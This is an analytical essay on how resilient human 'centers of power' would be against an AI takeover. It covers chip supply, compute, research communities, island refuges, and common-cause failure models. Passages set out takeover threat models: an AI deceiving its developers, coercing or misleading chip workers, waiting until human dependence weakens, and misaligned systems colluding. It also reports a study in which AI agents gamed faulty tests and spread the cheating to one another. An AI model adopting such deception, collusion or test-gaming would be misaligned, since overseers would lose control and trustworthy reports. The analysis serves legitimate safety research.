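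This gap matters more if a defender needs to match the attacker than if it only needs enough computing power for particular jobs. If AI systems on each side are searching for weaknesses in the other's software, the side with 14 times the computing power has a large advantage. But according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the leading data centers of mid-2024 had the equivalent of only 100,000 H100s, so Horinger is close to what was then the world's best. It could run capable models for engineers, doctors and planners, which would be very valuable to a country trying to rebuild.

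### Installed chips and new ones

Losing every leading-edge chip factory would make little difference to a struggle lasting a few weeks. Installed chips would keep working, and new ones would go on arriving for a while, because a finished chip ships about 16 weeks after its processor is made. But military strikes on data centers, such as those on Amazon's in March 2026, remove computing power immediately.

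Estimates of how long installed chips last vary, partly because they measure different things. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data uses a typical lifespan of three to six years. An expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) thought that AI chips would probably break down after five to ten years but were worth running for only three to five. Chips stop being worth running before they break because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, so people would keep using their old chips if no newer ones were coming.

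About 9 percent of AI chips fail each year, according to David Bader, a data scientist quoted in the same article. TrendForce, a market research firm, reports the same rate, calculated from Meta's training of its Llama 3 model. Over 54 days, faults in Meta's 16,384 chips or their memory interrupted the training 220 times. At 9 percent a year, 62 percent of chips would still work after five years and half after a little more than seven.

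The true rate may be lower, since technicians can repair some faults. Goedecke, a software engineer, collected examples of chips lasting longer. Google has said that some of its eight-year-old AI chips are still in full use, and the head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server using the A100, a chip from 2020. One person reported that a university cluster had lost less than 20 percent of its chips in six years, or under 4 percent a year. These are anecdotes, and two of them come from companies that benefit when customers and investors believe that chips last. They still suggest that a sudden collapse of the installed stock is unlikely, as long as people can supply electricity, cooling and maintenance.

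Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. At that rate, around 60 percent of all the computing power ever sold was sold in the past year. If production stopped, then a year later the world would have roughly 40 percent of the computing power it would have had with continued growth at that rate, even if every installed chip still worked.

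Replacing the factories would take years. A single factory for the newest processes costs more than $30 billion, and MacroPolo, a research site on China's economy, says one EUV machine takes 18 months to build. Money does not remove every delay. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* describes TSMC's Arizona project as still working through problems with training, permits and suppliers after its first factory had opened, even though it had the company's own experts and a functioning world economy to rely on. Data centers are quicker to replace. The large ones Epoch AI followed took 1 to 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt, though a new building is of little use without chips.

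Data centers therefore belong on the list for resistance, and leading-edge factories mainly on the list for rebuilding. Older factories also belong on the rebuilding list, and may be more important there. Industries that directly use chips produce almost $6 trillion of value a year, according to Insurance Journal, and many of the chips in cars and industrial machines are older types. Survivors could repair a power grid or restart a car plant without an EUV machine. China has more than 26 percent of the world's contract chipmaking capacity, so a world that lost access to Taiwan could still make many ordinary chips, though it would be much worse at making frontier AI.

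### What a hostile AI would have to keep running

An AI system trying to seize power would have to keep part of this industry running, because its own survival would depend on it. That is harder than disabling the industry, since the failure of any necessary step stops production. Suppose that chip production has five necessary steps and that the AI system has a 90 percent chance (an invented figure) of keeping each one going. If the steps are independent, it has about a 59 percent chance of keeping all five going. The real chance could be higher, since an AI system able to secure one factory's cooperation could probably secure another's. It could also be lower, because the real chain has many more than five steps.

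Chips need constant electricity and cooling, but they need replacing only over years. If 9 percent of them failed each year and nobody made any more, the stock would take about 24 years to fall to a tenth of its original size. Chips probably fail faster as they age, so the real time would be shorter. Even so, an AI system that controlled enough data centers and power plants would have years to solve the problem of chip production. Cutting off its supply of new chips would limit its growth but would not stop the system.

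A misaligned AI might need only a small part of the stock of AI chips. Customers had received the equivalent of about 15 million H100s by late 2025. One percent of that is 150,000, which is less than two sites the size of Horinger would hold. If an AI could pursue its goals with that many, it would need only to hold a few sites and keep them powered, and people would have to take away more than 99 percent of the stock to stop it.

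The simplest way for an AI system to keep the industry running would be to leave its human workers in place. It could pay them, threaten them or let them believe that they still worked for people. The workers could then refuse to work, a form of power that a list of armies leaves out. This would count as resistance capacity only if they knew what they were working for, could act together and were willing to accept the consequences. Technicians receiving ordinary instructions from what looked like their usual managers would have no reason to refuse.

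Threatening chip engineers might not work well either. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines*, an essay about a possible Chinese invasion, argues that much of TSMC's lead depends on its engineers and on knowledge that only a few people hold, and that an invader would struggle to gain their cooperation. An AI system would have some of the same trouble, though less if it had already learned what the engineers know. It could learn a great deal by working alongside them for several years before any takeover.

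Running the industry without people would be much harder. The AI system would need machines that could do the physical work in chip factories, at ASML and its essential suppliers, and in the power plants, mines and chemical works that support them. But it would not have to reproduce all of today's industry. Huawei's chips show that an older process can produce usable AI chips, and a system with no customers or competitors might accept slow, wasteful ones. Each compromise would reduce the number of factories and workers it needs.

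An AI system that can plan ahead would understand this dependence on human workers and might wait until it was weaker. The dependence protects people most now, while chip production needs many skilled workers, and will protect them less as companies automate that work for commercial reasons. An analyst who counts it as a protection should estimate how many people the chip supply chain still needs and update that estimate as often as the count of chips.

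## Counting research communities and isolated regions

Most researchers and remote populations could do little to stop a takeover, so they count mainly as groups that could help rebuild after one. But people with enough knowledge and equipment might eventually build a rival to the AI systems that had defeated them, so those systems would have reason to treat laboratories, as well as armies, as threats.

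### Researchers worldwide

The world had 1,486 researchers per million people in 2023, according to the UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026), which uses UNESCO data. With a world population of about 8.1 billion, that comes to roughly 12 million researchers. These figures are in full-time equivalents, so two people who each spend half their time on research count as one.

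Eastern and South-Eastern Asia has 41.2 percent of these researchers, Europe and Northern America have 41.0 percent, and the rest of the world has about 18 percent. These shares give an effective number of regions between 2.7 and 2.9. Sub-Saharan Africa has 88 researchers per million people. Australia and New Zealand have 4,864, the highest density of any region, but they have little more than 1 percent of the world total because their populations are small.

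The data on researchers by country are older. CONAHEC's *Report Shows Global Disparities in Where Researchers Work* cites UNESCO figures for 2013 that put 22.2 percent of researchers in the European Union, 19.1 percent in China, 16.7 percent in the United States, 8.5 percent in Japan and 5.7 percent in Russia. If the EU counts as one country, the effective number of countries is between 7 and 8. Asia's share has grown since then, but research is still far less concentrated than AI computing power, for which the effective number is below 2.

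Many of these 12 million people are not scientists. OECD (2026) counts engineers and managers who design and oversee research projects as researchers, and they would be useful in a recovery. The totals leave out technicians, who may be just as useful. Germany had 500,166 researchers in 2023, about 4 percent of the world total, and another 324,230 technical and support staff, according to *R&D personnel in selected EU and OECD countries*, a table from BMFTR, the German research ministry. About two-thirds of the two groups combined worked for businesses.

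National research systems are a better unit to count than individual researchers, because a government can keep a system running and direct it toward urgent work. A researcher who depends on an employer for a laboratory, a salary and electricity is not a center of power. For preserving knowledge, the raw count of these systems is the better guide, since one small country that still knew how to make fertilizer or electrical transformers could teach the others.

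### AI developers and downloadable models

Far fewer organizations can train frontier AI. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, counts four substantive providers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer's own service. A looser count would add companies whose models come close to the leaders. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports that a model from the Chinese company Moonshot scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a widely used index, and lists Xiaomi, DeepSeek and Meta among Moonshot's other competitors. Adding these four companies and Amazon brings the total to about nine developers, all in the United States or China.

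These developers could help resist a takeover as well as rebuild after one. Their staff may be the first to notice that a system is misbehaving, and they can stop running it. But a takeover might begin inside one of these companies, and the AI system would then first have to deceive the people best placed to stop it.

Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run or modify the model, and the developer cannot take the weights back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured how far these models trail the leaders by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind on December 3. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days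 behind.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The private benchmarks are probably a better guide, since developers cannot train a model on questions they have not seen. All these figures may understate the lag behind the most capable systems because, as Raschka points out, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

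Downloading a model is much easier than running it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte to one byte each, they take up 1.5 to 3 terabytes, which would fit on one hard drive. Loading them to run the model would take about 20 to 40 H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Many universities, companies and governments have that much hardware, though very few could train a successor.

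After a collapse, a stored model could help people repair a water system or diagnose an illness, as long as they had electricity and working chips. Survivors would get the most from these models in the first few years, before many chips had failed and while they most needed to replace missing experts. Each group with a copy, chips and its own power supply could decide for itself how to use them, although groups running the same model would all be affected by its faults.

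### Whether an AI would fear a second superintelligence

An AI that had defeated every army might still not be secure. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) that a humanity able to build one superintelligence could build another. People alone might have no chance against the first, but the second could be a serious competitor. Soares thinks it would be easier for the AI to get rid of people than to make all its infrastructure safe from any rival they might produce. The AI could try to monitor everyone instead, but some clever people would try to evade it.

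If Soares is right, an AI system has to consider what people could do later as well as what they can do now. A disarmed country with good computer scientists might be a greater threat to it than a well-armed country without any.

One reply is that researchers without chips and power are no near-term threat. Training a frontier model takes a large data center, and replacing lost chips takes factories that only a working industrial economy can build. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?*, an explainer from the website AISafety.info, describes a similar view among forecasters, that an AI might ignore people in remote places because they would pose no threat, at least until they started rebuilding civilization. Rebuilding requires mines, power stations and factories, which would be hard to hide, so an AI in control could wait for signs of them before intervening.

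Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued more broadly in a comment on Soares's essay that even a moderately advanced civilization could use much less than a trillionth of its resources and have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of being seriously inconvenienced by humanity. Another commenter added that assigning several superintelligent AI police to each person would take few resources compared with keeping the person alive. Both are guesses about systems far more advanced than any that exist. Christiano also thought that weaker AI systems might find it hard to make sure people weren't a threat without killing them.

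Soares's argument is therefore strongest soon after a takeover, before the AI systems have had time to build much. People are also most likely to have working chips then. Downloadable models make this period more dangerous for the AI systems, because researchers could start from a stored model instead of repeating its training. The researchers would still need enough computing power to improve it greatly, and they would be competing with systems that had a long head start.

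Much depends on whether the AI systems could find the chips. Smugglers have moved large numbers of AI chips into China despite American efforts to stop them. AI systems might track hardware better than customs officers do, but its owners would be determined to hide it. A research community belongs on the list for resistance if it has its own chips and power supply. If it has lost both but could eventually replace them, it belongs only on the list for rebuilding.

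### Studies of island refuges

Researchers who study refuges look for places where people could survive a global catastrophe and later help the rest of the world recover. In *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes*, Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra emphasize isolation and self-sufficiency, and consider refuges underground and in space. The New Zealand researchers Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson have instead studied places where many people already live.

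Their first study, *The prioritization of island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics* (2020), compared island countries as places to survive a disease that might kill almost everyone else. They noted that it omitted some important questions, such as how quickly a government could close its borders. Their later *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats* combined 14 international indices into a score from 0 to 1. Australia scored highest at 0.71, followed by New Zealand at 0.64 and Iceland at 0.58.

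*Islands, nuclear winter, and trade disruption as a human existential risk factor*, by Boyd and Wilson, estimates how much food 38 island countries could produce in a nuclear winter, when soot from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. It starts with each country's food production and reduces it according to models of crop failure. In the worst scenario, only Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu could still supply at least 2,200 kilocalories per person per day, roughly what people need to avoid losing weight. Australia would have enough left over to feed tens of millions more people.

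Next, they compared the islands on 13 factors thought to help a society keep its institutions and technology:

- food, energy and manufacturing
- infrastructure, communications and access to trading partners
- social cohesion, social capital and political stability
- defense, education, health security and population

Australia had the best average rank, followed by New Zealand and Iceland. The average can hide a serious weakness because it gives internet use as much weight as manufacturing. All three have very little of the world's industry. On the index of manufactured exports that Boyd and Wilson used, where China scores 1, Australia scores 0.042, New Zealand 0.0079 and Iceland 0.00057.

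Boyd and Wilson's case study of New Zealand shows how heavily an isolated country can depend on trade. New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery and imports all its refined fuel. It also imports tires, lubricants, electronics and many spare parts, and often flies in foreign experts to repair essential machinery. Trucks carry almost all its food. Boyd and Wilson think that without trade the country could decline to an 18th-century farming economy. They disagree with the philosopher Toby Ord, who had suggested that New Zealand would probably come through a nuclear war with most of its technology and institutions intact.

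Even the food supply is less certain than the threshold suggests. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production* found that New Zealand's frost-resistant crops, at current production levels, could not feed the whole population after a nuclear war. The country also exports a lot of milk and meat, so people need not starve, but farmers and officials would have to reorganize the food system as fuel ran out.

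In *No Place to Hide?*, Jehn, Rössler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 152 documents on seven kinds of catastrophe, including nuclear war, pandemics and large cyberattacks. They found no place that could withstand all of them. Australia did best, though even it would need continued trade and cooperation. They warn that their country comparisons are illustrative. The review isn't fully independent support for the earlier rankings, because Boyd co-wrote it and it draws on Boyd and Wilson's work.

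None of the seven catastrophes is an AI takeover. Unlike soot or a virus, a misaligned AI could search for survivors, and an ocean that slows a virus would not slow the AI's messages. The island studies are good evidence about who could feed themselves and keep some industry after a takeover had failed or the AI systems had stopped working, but they provide little evidence about who could hold out against AI systems that were still in control.

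### Uncontacted peoples and Antarctic stations

Survival International's *Uncontacted Indigenous Peoples* (2025) counts at least 196 Indigenous peoples or groups who avoid contact with outsiders. They live in ten countries, with 124 in Brazil. Mongabay's *Report urges full protection of world's 196 uncontacted Indigenous peoples* (2025) lists 188 in South America, six in Asia and two in the Pacific. Some are whole peoples, such as the Sentinelese in India, while others are part of larger tribes.

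These groups can feed, house and treat themselves without trade, so the collapse of industrial society might not harm them directly. It might help some of them, since logging threatens nearly 65 percent. But they have no factories or technical libraries, and they have chosen to stay away from societies that do. Other survivors could not safely ask them for help, because contact can spread disease, which according to Survival International typically kills more than 80 percent of newly contacted peoples in the Brazilian Amazon.

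Antarctica has about 70 research stations, equipped with radios and generators and staffed by scientists, engineers, mechanics and doctors. Around 5,000 people live there in summer and 1,000 in winter. The staff could preserve skills and records for a while, but they import their food and fuel and cannot farm outdoors. Few children live there. To contribute to a recovery, the staff would have to leave before their supplies ran out and find somewhere they could grow food.

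Regions of small farms might contribute more than the Amazon's uncontacted groups or the Antarctic stations. Jehn and colleagues report that places using little fertilizer or pesticide should be able to maintain their harvests after a loss of infrastructure. Many of these regions are not isolated, but they have far more people and could feed specialists who do not farm.

### How many people a recovery would need

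Estimates of the smallest viable population differ by a factor of several hundred, mainly because the researchers were estimating different things. Jean-Marc Salotti, a French engineer, calculated in 2020 that 110 people could sustain a settlement on Mars. He compared the hours of work the settlers would need to do with the hours they would have, assuming they arrived with suitable equipment. A 2007 review of 212 species by Lochran Traill and colleagues found a median minimum population of about 4,200 for long-term survival. The anthropologist Cameron Smith recommended about 40,000 people for a voyage between stars lasting several generations, to allow for inbreeding and disasters.

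These are estimates of how many people it takes to avoid dying out. Restoring industry takes many more, because miners, machinists, chemists and electrical engineers can specialize only if other people produce their food and there is enough demand for their work. Britain had about 8 million people when its Industrial Revolution began around 1760, and it could trade with much of the world. New Zealand has more than 5 million people and still relies on other countries for most complex machinery. It could make more of its own if it had to, but would first need machines and materials that it now imports.

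A small group would therefore need a long time just to grow. At 1 percent a year, which would be fast for preindustrial farmers, 5,000 people would take about 740 years to reach 8 million. Salotti's 110 settlers would take about 1,100 years. At 0.1 percent a year, the 5,000 would need more than 7,000 years.

### How long industry would take to return

People began farming about 12,000 years ago, but the Industrial Revolution started only a little over 200 years before the first microprocessor in 1971. If New Zealand declined to an 18th-century economy and then recovered at the historical pace, it would need about two centuries to make simple computer chips, and longer to make chips suitable for frontier AI.

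Survivors could progress faster than their ancestors did because they would know what was possible and could use existing books, tools and scrap metal. But they might have fewer experts to learn from, and earlier generations have used much of the coal, oil and ore that was easiest to reach. Two centuries is a reasonable middle estimate for a large farming society that kept its books, though half or double that would not be surprising. For a few thousand people who had lost their technical knowledge, thousands of years is more realistic.

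A country that kept its power stations, machine shops and trained workers might recover in decades. But damage to part of an economy can stop much of the rest. Jehn and colleagues cite Japan in the Second World War, where losing around 30 percent of industrial capacity reduced production by about 80 percent. Japan rebuilt within a generation, but it had tens of millions of skilled people and could import materials and machines from countries with working factories. After a worldwide collapse, there might be no such suppliers.

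These times assume that nobody interferes. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* argues that a superintelligence in control of the world could expand its industry exponentially, doubling it much faster than people are used to. After two centuries, it would have so much more industry than the survivors that their recovery would hardly matter unless the AI chose to allow it.

### Survivors who could not rebuild

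Survivors who have no way to rebuild industry do not count as a center of power, because they could neither resist a takeover nor restore what humanity needs to shape its future. They might live well in a world run by AI systems but have no say in what became of civilization. Their survival could prevent human extinction but would do little to prevent disempowerment.

| Group | Raw count | What it could contribute | Center for rebuilding? |
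|---|---:|---|---|
| Frontier AI developers, broadly defined | about 9 | Knowledge of how to train advanced AI | Only with chips, power and industry |
| Food-secure islands with some modern industry | 3 | Food, institutions and skilled workers | Australia probably; New Zealand if it prepares; Iceland doubtful |
| Food-secure islands with little industry | 2 | Food and a stable population | Not alone |
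| Uncontacted groups | at least 196 | Survival without trade | No |
| Antarctic stations | about 70 | Skills and records for a short time | No |

The table omits national research systems because their number depends on how broad a range of skills a country needs in order to rebuild. Those backed by substantial domestic industry are the strongest candidates for rebuilding, and many are in countries already counted for their armies. Australia's government, universities and farms should count as one center if none of them could rebuild without the others.

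The hardest groups to count are those that might recover after thousands of years. Everyone's ancestors were once foragers, so a small surviving population always has some chance of building cities and factories again. If the AI systems had stopped working, that chance would be a reason not to call the loss of power permanent. An analyst could choose a time limit, such as 200 years, and count only groups that could plausibly restore industry within it. Slower groups could be listed separately, with an estimate of their chance of ever recovering.

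## Testing whether the centers would fail together

The world has nine nuclear states, about 174 militaries and probably hundreds of large AI data centers. An analyst can conclude little from these counts without knowing what could make several centers of power fail at once. Defeating nine governments one by one would be much harder for an AI system than defeating all nine through a weakness they shared.

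### How one shared weakness changes the odds

Suppose that each of n centers has a chance q of failing on its own, and that there is also a chance c of a common cause that disables all of them. Then:

P(all n centers fail) = c + (1 − c) × qⁿ

The first term is the chance of the common cause. The second covers the cases without one, where the centers have to fail separately, so their chances of failing are multiplied together.

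Nobody has data on AI takeovers, so these numbers are only illustrative. If nine centers each have a 50 percent chance of failing independently, the chance that all nine fail is 0.2 percent. Adding a 5 percent chance of a common cause that makes them all fail raises that to about 5.2 percent. Doubling the number of centers to 18 then hardly reduces the risk, while halving the chance of the common cause cuts it almost in half.

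| Chance each center fails alone (q) | Chance of a common cause (c) | All 9 fail | All 18 fail |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.0004% |
| 50% | 5% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 2.7% | 2.5% |
| 90% | 0% | 38.7% | 15.0% |
| 90% | 5% | 41.8% | 19.3% |

The last two rows are an exception. Against an attacker that could defeat each center nine times out of ten, doubling the number of centers still cuts the risk by more than half, even with the common cause. Extra centers stop helping only once separate failures have become much less likely than a shared one.

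Reliability engineers have studied this problem for about 50 years, with the nuclear industry leading the way. Their most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. As Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain, it splits a component's failure rate, λ, into an independent part and a shared part:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

β is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a common cause. The formula for centers applies the same idea to a single crisis instead of a rate over time. Each center's total chance of failing is c + (1 − c)q, so β is c divided by that total. With c at 5 percent and q at 50 percent, β is about 9.5 percent.

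That is high by engineering standards, but within the usual range. A checklist in the international safety standard IEC 61508 gives β values of 0.5 to 5 percent for signal-processing units and 1 to 10 percent for sensors and parts such as valves. An older checklist goes up to 30 percent for the worst designs. If β were 30 percent and q still 50 percent, c and the chance of losing all nine centers would both be about 18 percent.

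These checklists are a rough guide at best. Rausand and Lundteigen report complaints that the IEC questions are ambiguous and the scores unexplained. The checklists also cover equipment that fails by accident, whereas an AI system would look for shared weaknesses. An analyst therefore has reason to choose a higher value than an engineer would.

However, the beta-factor model assumes that every common cause disables every center, and many would leave some working. Suppose a shared event has a 5 percent chance of happening and, if it happens, each center has a 90 percent chance of failing. All nine centers fail about 2.1 percent of the time, and all 18 about 0.8 percent. Adding centers helps again, because each additional center might survive the event.

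Uncertainty about the AI system's strength works like a common cause of failure, even if the centers share nothing. Suppose the system is equally likely to be strong or weak, and each center has a 90 percent chance of failing against a strong system and a 10 percent chance against a weak one. Each center's average chance of failing is still 50 percent, but all nine fail about 19 percent of the time, compared with 0.2 percent if their failures were independent, because a system able to defeat one center can probably defeat the others. Since nobody knows how capable such a system would be, this uncertainty may matter more than any shared equipment.

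### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, groups its data centers into 39 regions, each with at least three "availability zones." According to *Iran's revenge*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), the zones in a region are physically separate but within 100 kilometers of each other. Each has its own power, cooling and network connections, so that if one fails, the others can take over its work.

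On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones hit two AWS facilities in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), and another landed near a facility in Bahrain and damaged it. Iran was retaliating for a joint US-Israeli military campaign. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, the strikes knocked out two of the three zones in AWS's UAE region, which was designed to survive the loss of one. The strikes also damaged buildings and cut off power, and water from fire suppression systems did further damage. Three major UAE banks reported disruptions, as did payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery service.

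The third UAE zone kept working at first, but AWS updates reproduced in Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026) show that some of its services were disrupted because they depended on the two damaged zones. Engineers would call this a cascading failure and distinguish it from the damage to the other two zones, which had a common cause in the attack. The difference matters to an analyst because moving the third zone farther away would not have removed its dependence on the other two.

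In April, AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain, which took the whole region offline. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026) reports that on September 15 AWS gave up on recovering data held only in Bahrain or only in one of the UAE zones. It was still working to restore the other two UAE zones, including the one that had survived the first strikes. AWS acknowledged in a status update, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, that the damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand."

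Most customers in both countries could restart their services elsewhere. AWS had recommended its regions in the United States, Europe and Asia, which were far from the fighting. But Christian (2026) explains in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that some banks, hospitals and government agencies could not legally move their data abroad, so they could not use those regions as backups and had to wait while the local facilities were down.

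Rausand and Lundteigen distinguish the root cause of a shared failure from the coupling factor, which makes several components vulnerable to that cause. For the three UAE zones, the root cause was a war and the coupling factor was location. The zones were fairly independent in a fire or a cooling failure, but much less so in a war. The number of independent centers therefore depends on the threat, and an analyst may need a separate count for each threat.

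Chan points out that earlier AWS disruptions, which involved software, caused widespread global outages, while the drone damage stayed local. Distance protected customers in March because drones have a limited range. It would give them much less protection from a software fault or an AI system that could reach every region through the network.

### What centers of power have in common

Cloud providers are a link between centers, since five companies own most of the world's AI computing power. Two governments that rent from the same company may keep their data on different continents and still depend on the same management software. AWS traced an outage in its Virginia region to a hidden defect in the software that automatically maintains internet address records for one of its databases. Neither customers nor other AWS services that relied on the database could open new connections to it.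 The defect was in automation that AWS had built partly to cope with hardware failures.

Buildings that have little else in common can depend on the same electricity supply. In an older incident in Sydney, bad weather caused a substation to fail, which cut utility power to several AWS facilities. AWS reported that backup power did not work as designed at one facility, which lost many servers. The incident shows that a shared weakness does not have to cause a shared failure. The outcome depends on whether each center has a backup that works without the shared resource, and on how long that backup lasts.

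Supply chain disruptions usually take longer to cause failures, since installed chips would keep working for years even if TSMC and ASML closed. Centers that share a supplier may therefore be independent during a month-long crisis but fail together over ten years. Any estimate of the chance of a common-cause failure should state the period it covers. That period might be days or weeks for resistance and would be much longer for rebuilding.

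Governments may also come to rely on the same AI models. Only about nine developers are at or near the frontier, so most governments that want the best models will have to get them from the same few companies. Suppose 30 governments use models from three developers to assess intelligence and screen messages. They still count as 30 centers because each can give its own orders. But if one developer's model misled its users about an attack, perhaps ten governments would make the same mistake at the same time. Downloading the model instead of renting it would not help, because every copy has the same flaws.

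### AI models that make the same mistakes

Buying from different developers helps only if their models fail in different ways. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 language models. In one dataset, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, whereas random guesses would have matched a third of the time. In another dataset, with 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for random guesses.

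Models from the same company tended to make more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. In the dataset of 71 models, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by about 2 percentage points, while a one-standard-deviation increase in either model's accuracy raised it by about 5. This weakens the protection governments can get from using several of the best models.

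Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 employers that each used a randomly chosen language model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. If the employers had chosen independently, 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interviews, but in the simulation about 20 percent received none. Some overlap in rejections is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. Still, the result shows how misleading it can be to multiply chances that are not independent.

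These models are old, but the problem persists. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, worse than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer on 98.4 percent of questions.

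That last figure is a reason to keep some variety. Among 15 governments using different models, at least one would usually get good advice, and one government noticing a takeover and telling the others might be enough. But that government would have to trust its own model when the other 14 gave different advice, and then persuade the other governments to trust it too.

Exam questions show that models share misconceptions, but this is weak evidence about what would happen in a takeover, because models that share misconceptions may not share goals or overlook the same attack. It would be more useful to know how often different models miss the same deception, which a government could measure before deciding which models to buy.

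### How cheating spreads between AI agents

AI systems can also fail together because they influence one another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents, about 80 percent of them copies of one OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions prohibited cheating and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish the task. Honest agents reported the fault or submitted correct code that failed the test, while cheating agents wrote code that gave the answer the test expected.

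When agents worked alone, 7 percent cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of each teammate's code and whether an automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents who saw that the check had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94 percent cheated, compared with 4 percent of those who saw only honest work.

Catching the cheats partly solved the problem. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record went on to cheat. Most had seen it marked as rejected, but they may have learned the method from the record anyway.

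Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the code of six neighbors but not whether the check had accepted it. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents submitted honest work. When the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of agents cheating grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. Across the networks, 44 percent of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2 percent of those without one.

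The effect did not always last. When the agents in these networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 followed the rule. In a smaller experiment, 70 percent of agents who had seen a cheat accepted cheated on a new problem later in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of other agents. But the difference largely disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Regularly restarting agents without their history might therefore limit this kind of spread.

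None of these agents was trying to seize power, and copying a shortcut on a coding problem is very different from helping with a takeover. The experiments are more useful as a warning against testing a model only in isolation. A developer that tested this model that way would have seen it cheat 7 percent of the time and might have concluded that many copies were unlikely to cheat together.

Using different models in a team could help. Claude Opus 5.5, the only Anthropic model in the experiments, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a teammate's accepted cheat, so a team that included it would at least have had one member reporting the problem. But Vaid also cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so it would be risky to assume that one company's models will always resist copying them.

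### Whether separately built AIs would work together

Many people hope that different AI systems will keep one another in check. The issue came up in a debate over *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In one of its endings, an AI system named Consensus-1 takes over the world and kills everyone. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, objected that in the scenario the leading AI becomes enormously more powerful while everyone else's defenses barely improve. Kokotajlo reposted the objection for discussion in July 2025 (*Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*).

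Buterin thinks that many separately defended communities, with capable AI of their own, would be very hard to overcome. This would require that local authorities run physical security, including defenses against drones and disease, and that the leading AI not control all of those authorities. Some countries already have local police forces, while others have strong national ones. Buterin expects the result to depend on what governments choose over the next few years. They could all rely on a single contractor or combine local development with open-source technology.

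Critics accept that if France secured its power grid and networks against hacking, an AI system might be unable to defeat it in a single surprise attack. But they argue that France could still lose a war against an AI-run military with the combined industry of the United States and China. Buterin answers that no single AI has to control the whole American military or police. The critics doubt that local police could resist a national army, though they think the army might buy AI from several companies for different units.

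They worry more basically that separately built AI systems might all be misaligned, and could then cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. In the formula, c would be the chance that all the systems are misaligned, multiplied by the chance that they would then cooperate successfully. If those chances were 20 percent and 25 percent, both invented figures, c would be the 5 percent in the worked example. Separate development can reduce either chance, but it may not reduce the first by much if every developer uses similar training methods.

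Misaligned systems might not cooperate with each other. One of them could report the rest in exchange for a reward. People can make credible promises through courts and contracts, while AI systems planning to break the law would have more trouble trusting one another. A small reward might be enough if the system that came forward had limited ambitions, and a few people could offer it without waiting for all of humanity to agree.

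The critics reply that people are unlikely to offer very ambitious systems a large enough share of future resources. Very capable systems could also make accusations and counteraccusations too complicated for people to judge. This second problem seems less serious if the evidence is simple, such as logs of an AI system trying to copy itself to an outside computer. An AI system that expected its rivals to report it would avoid leaving such evidence, which would limit what it could attempt.

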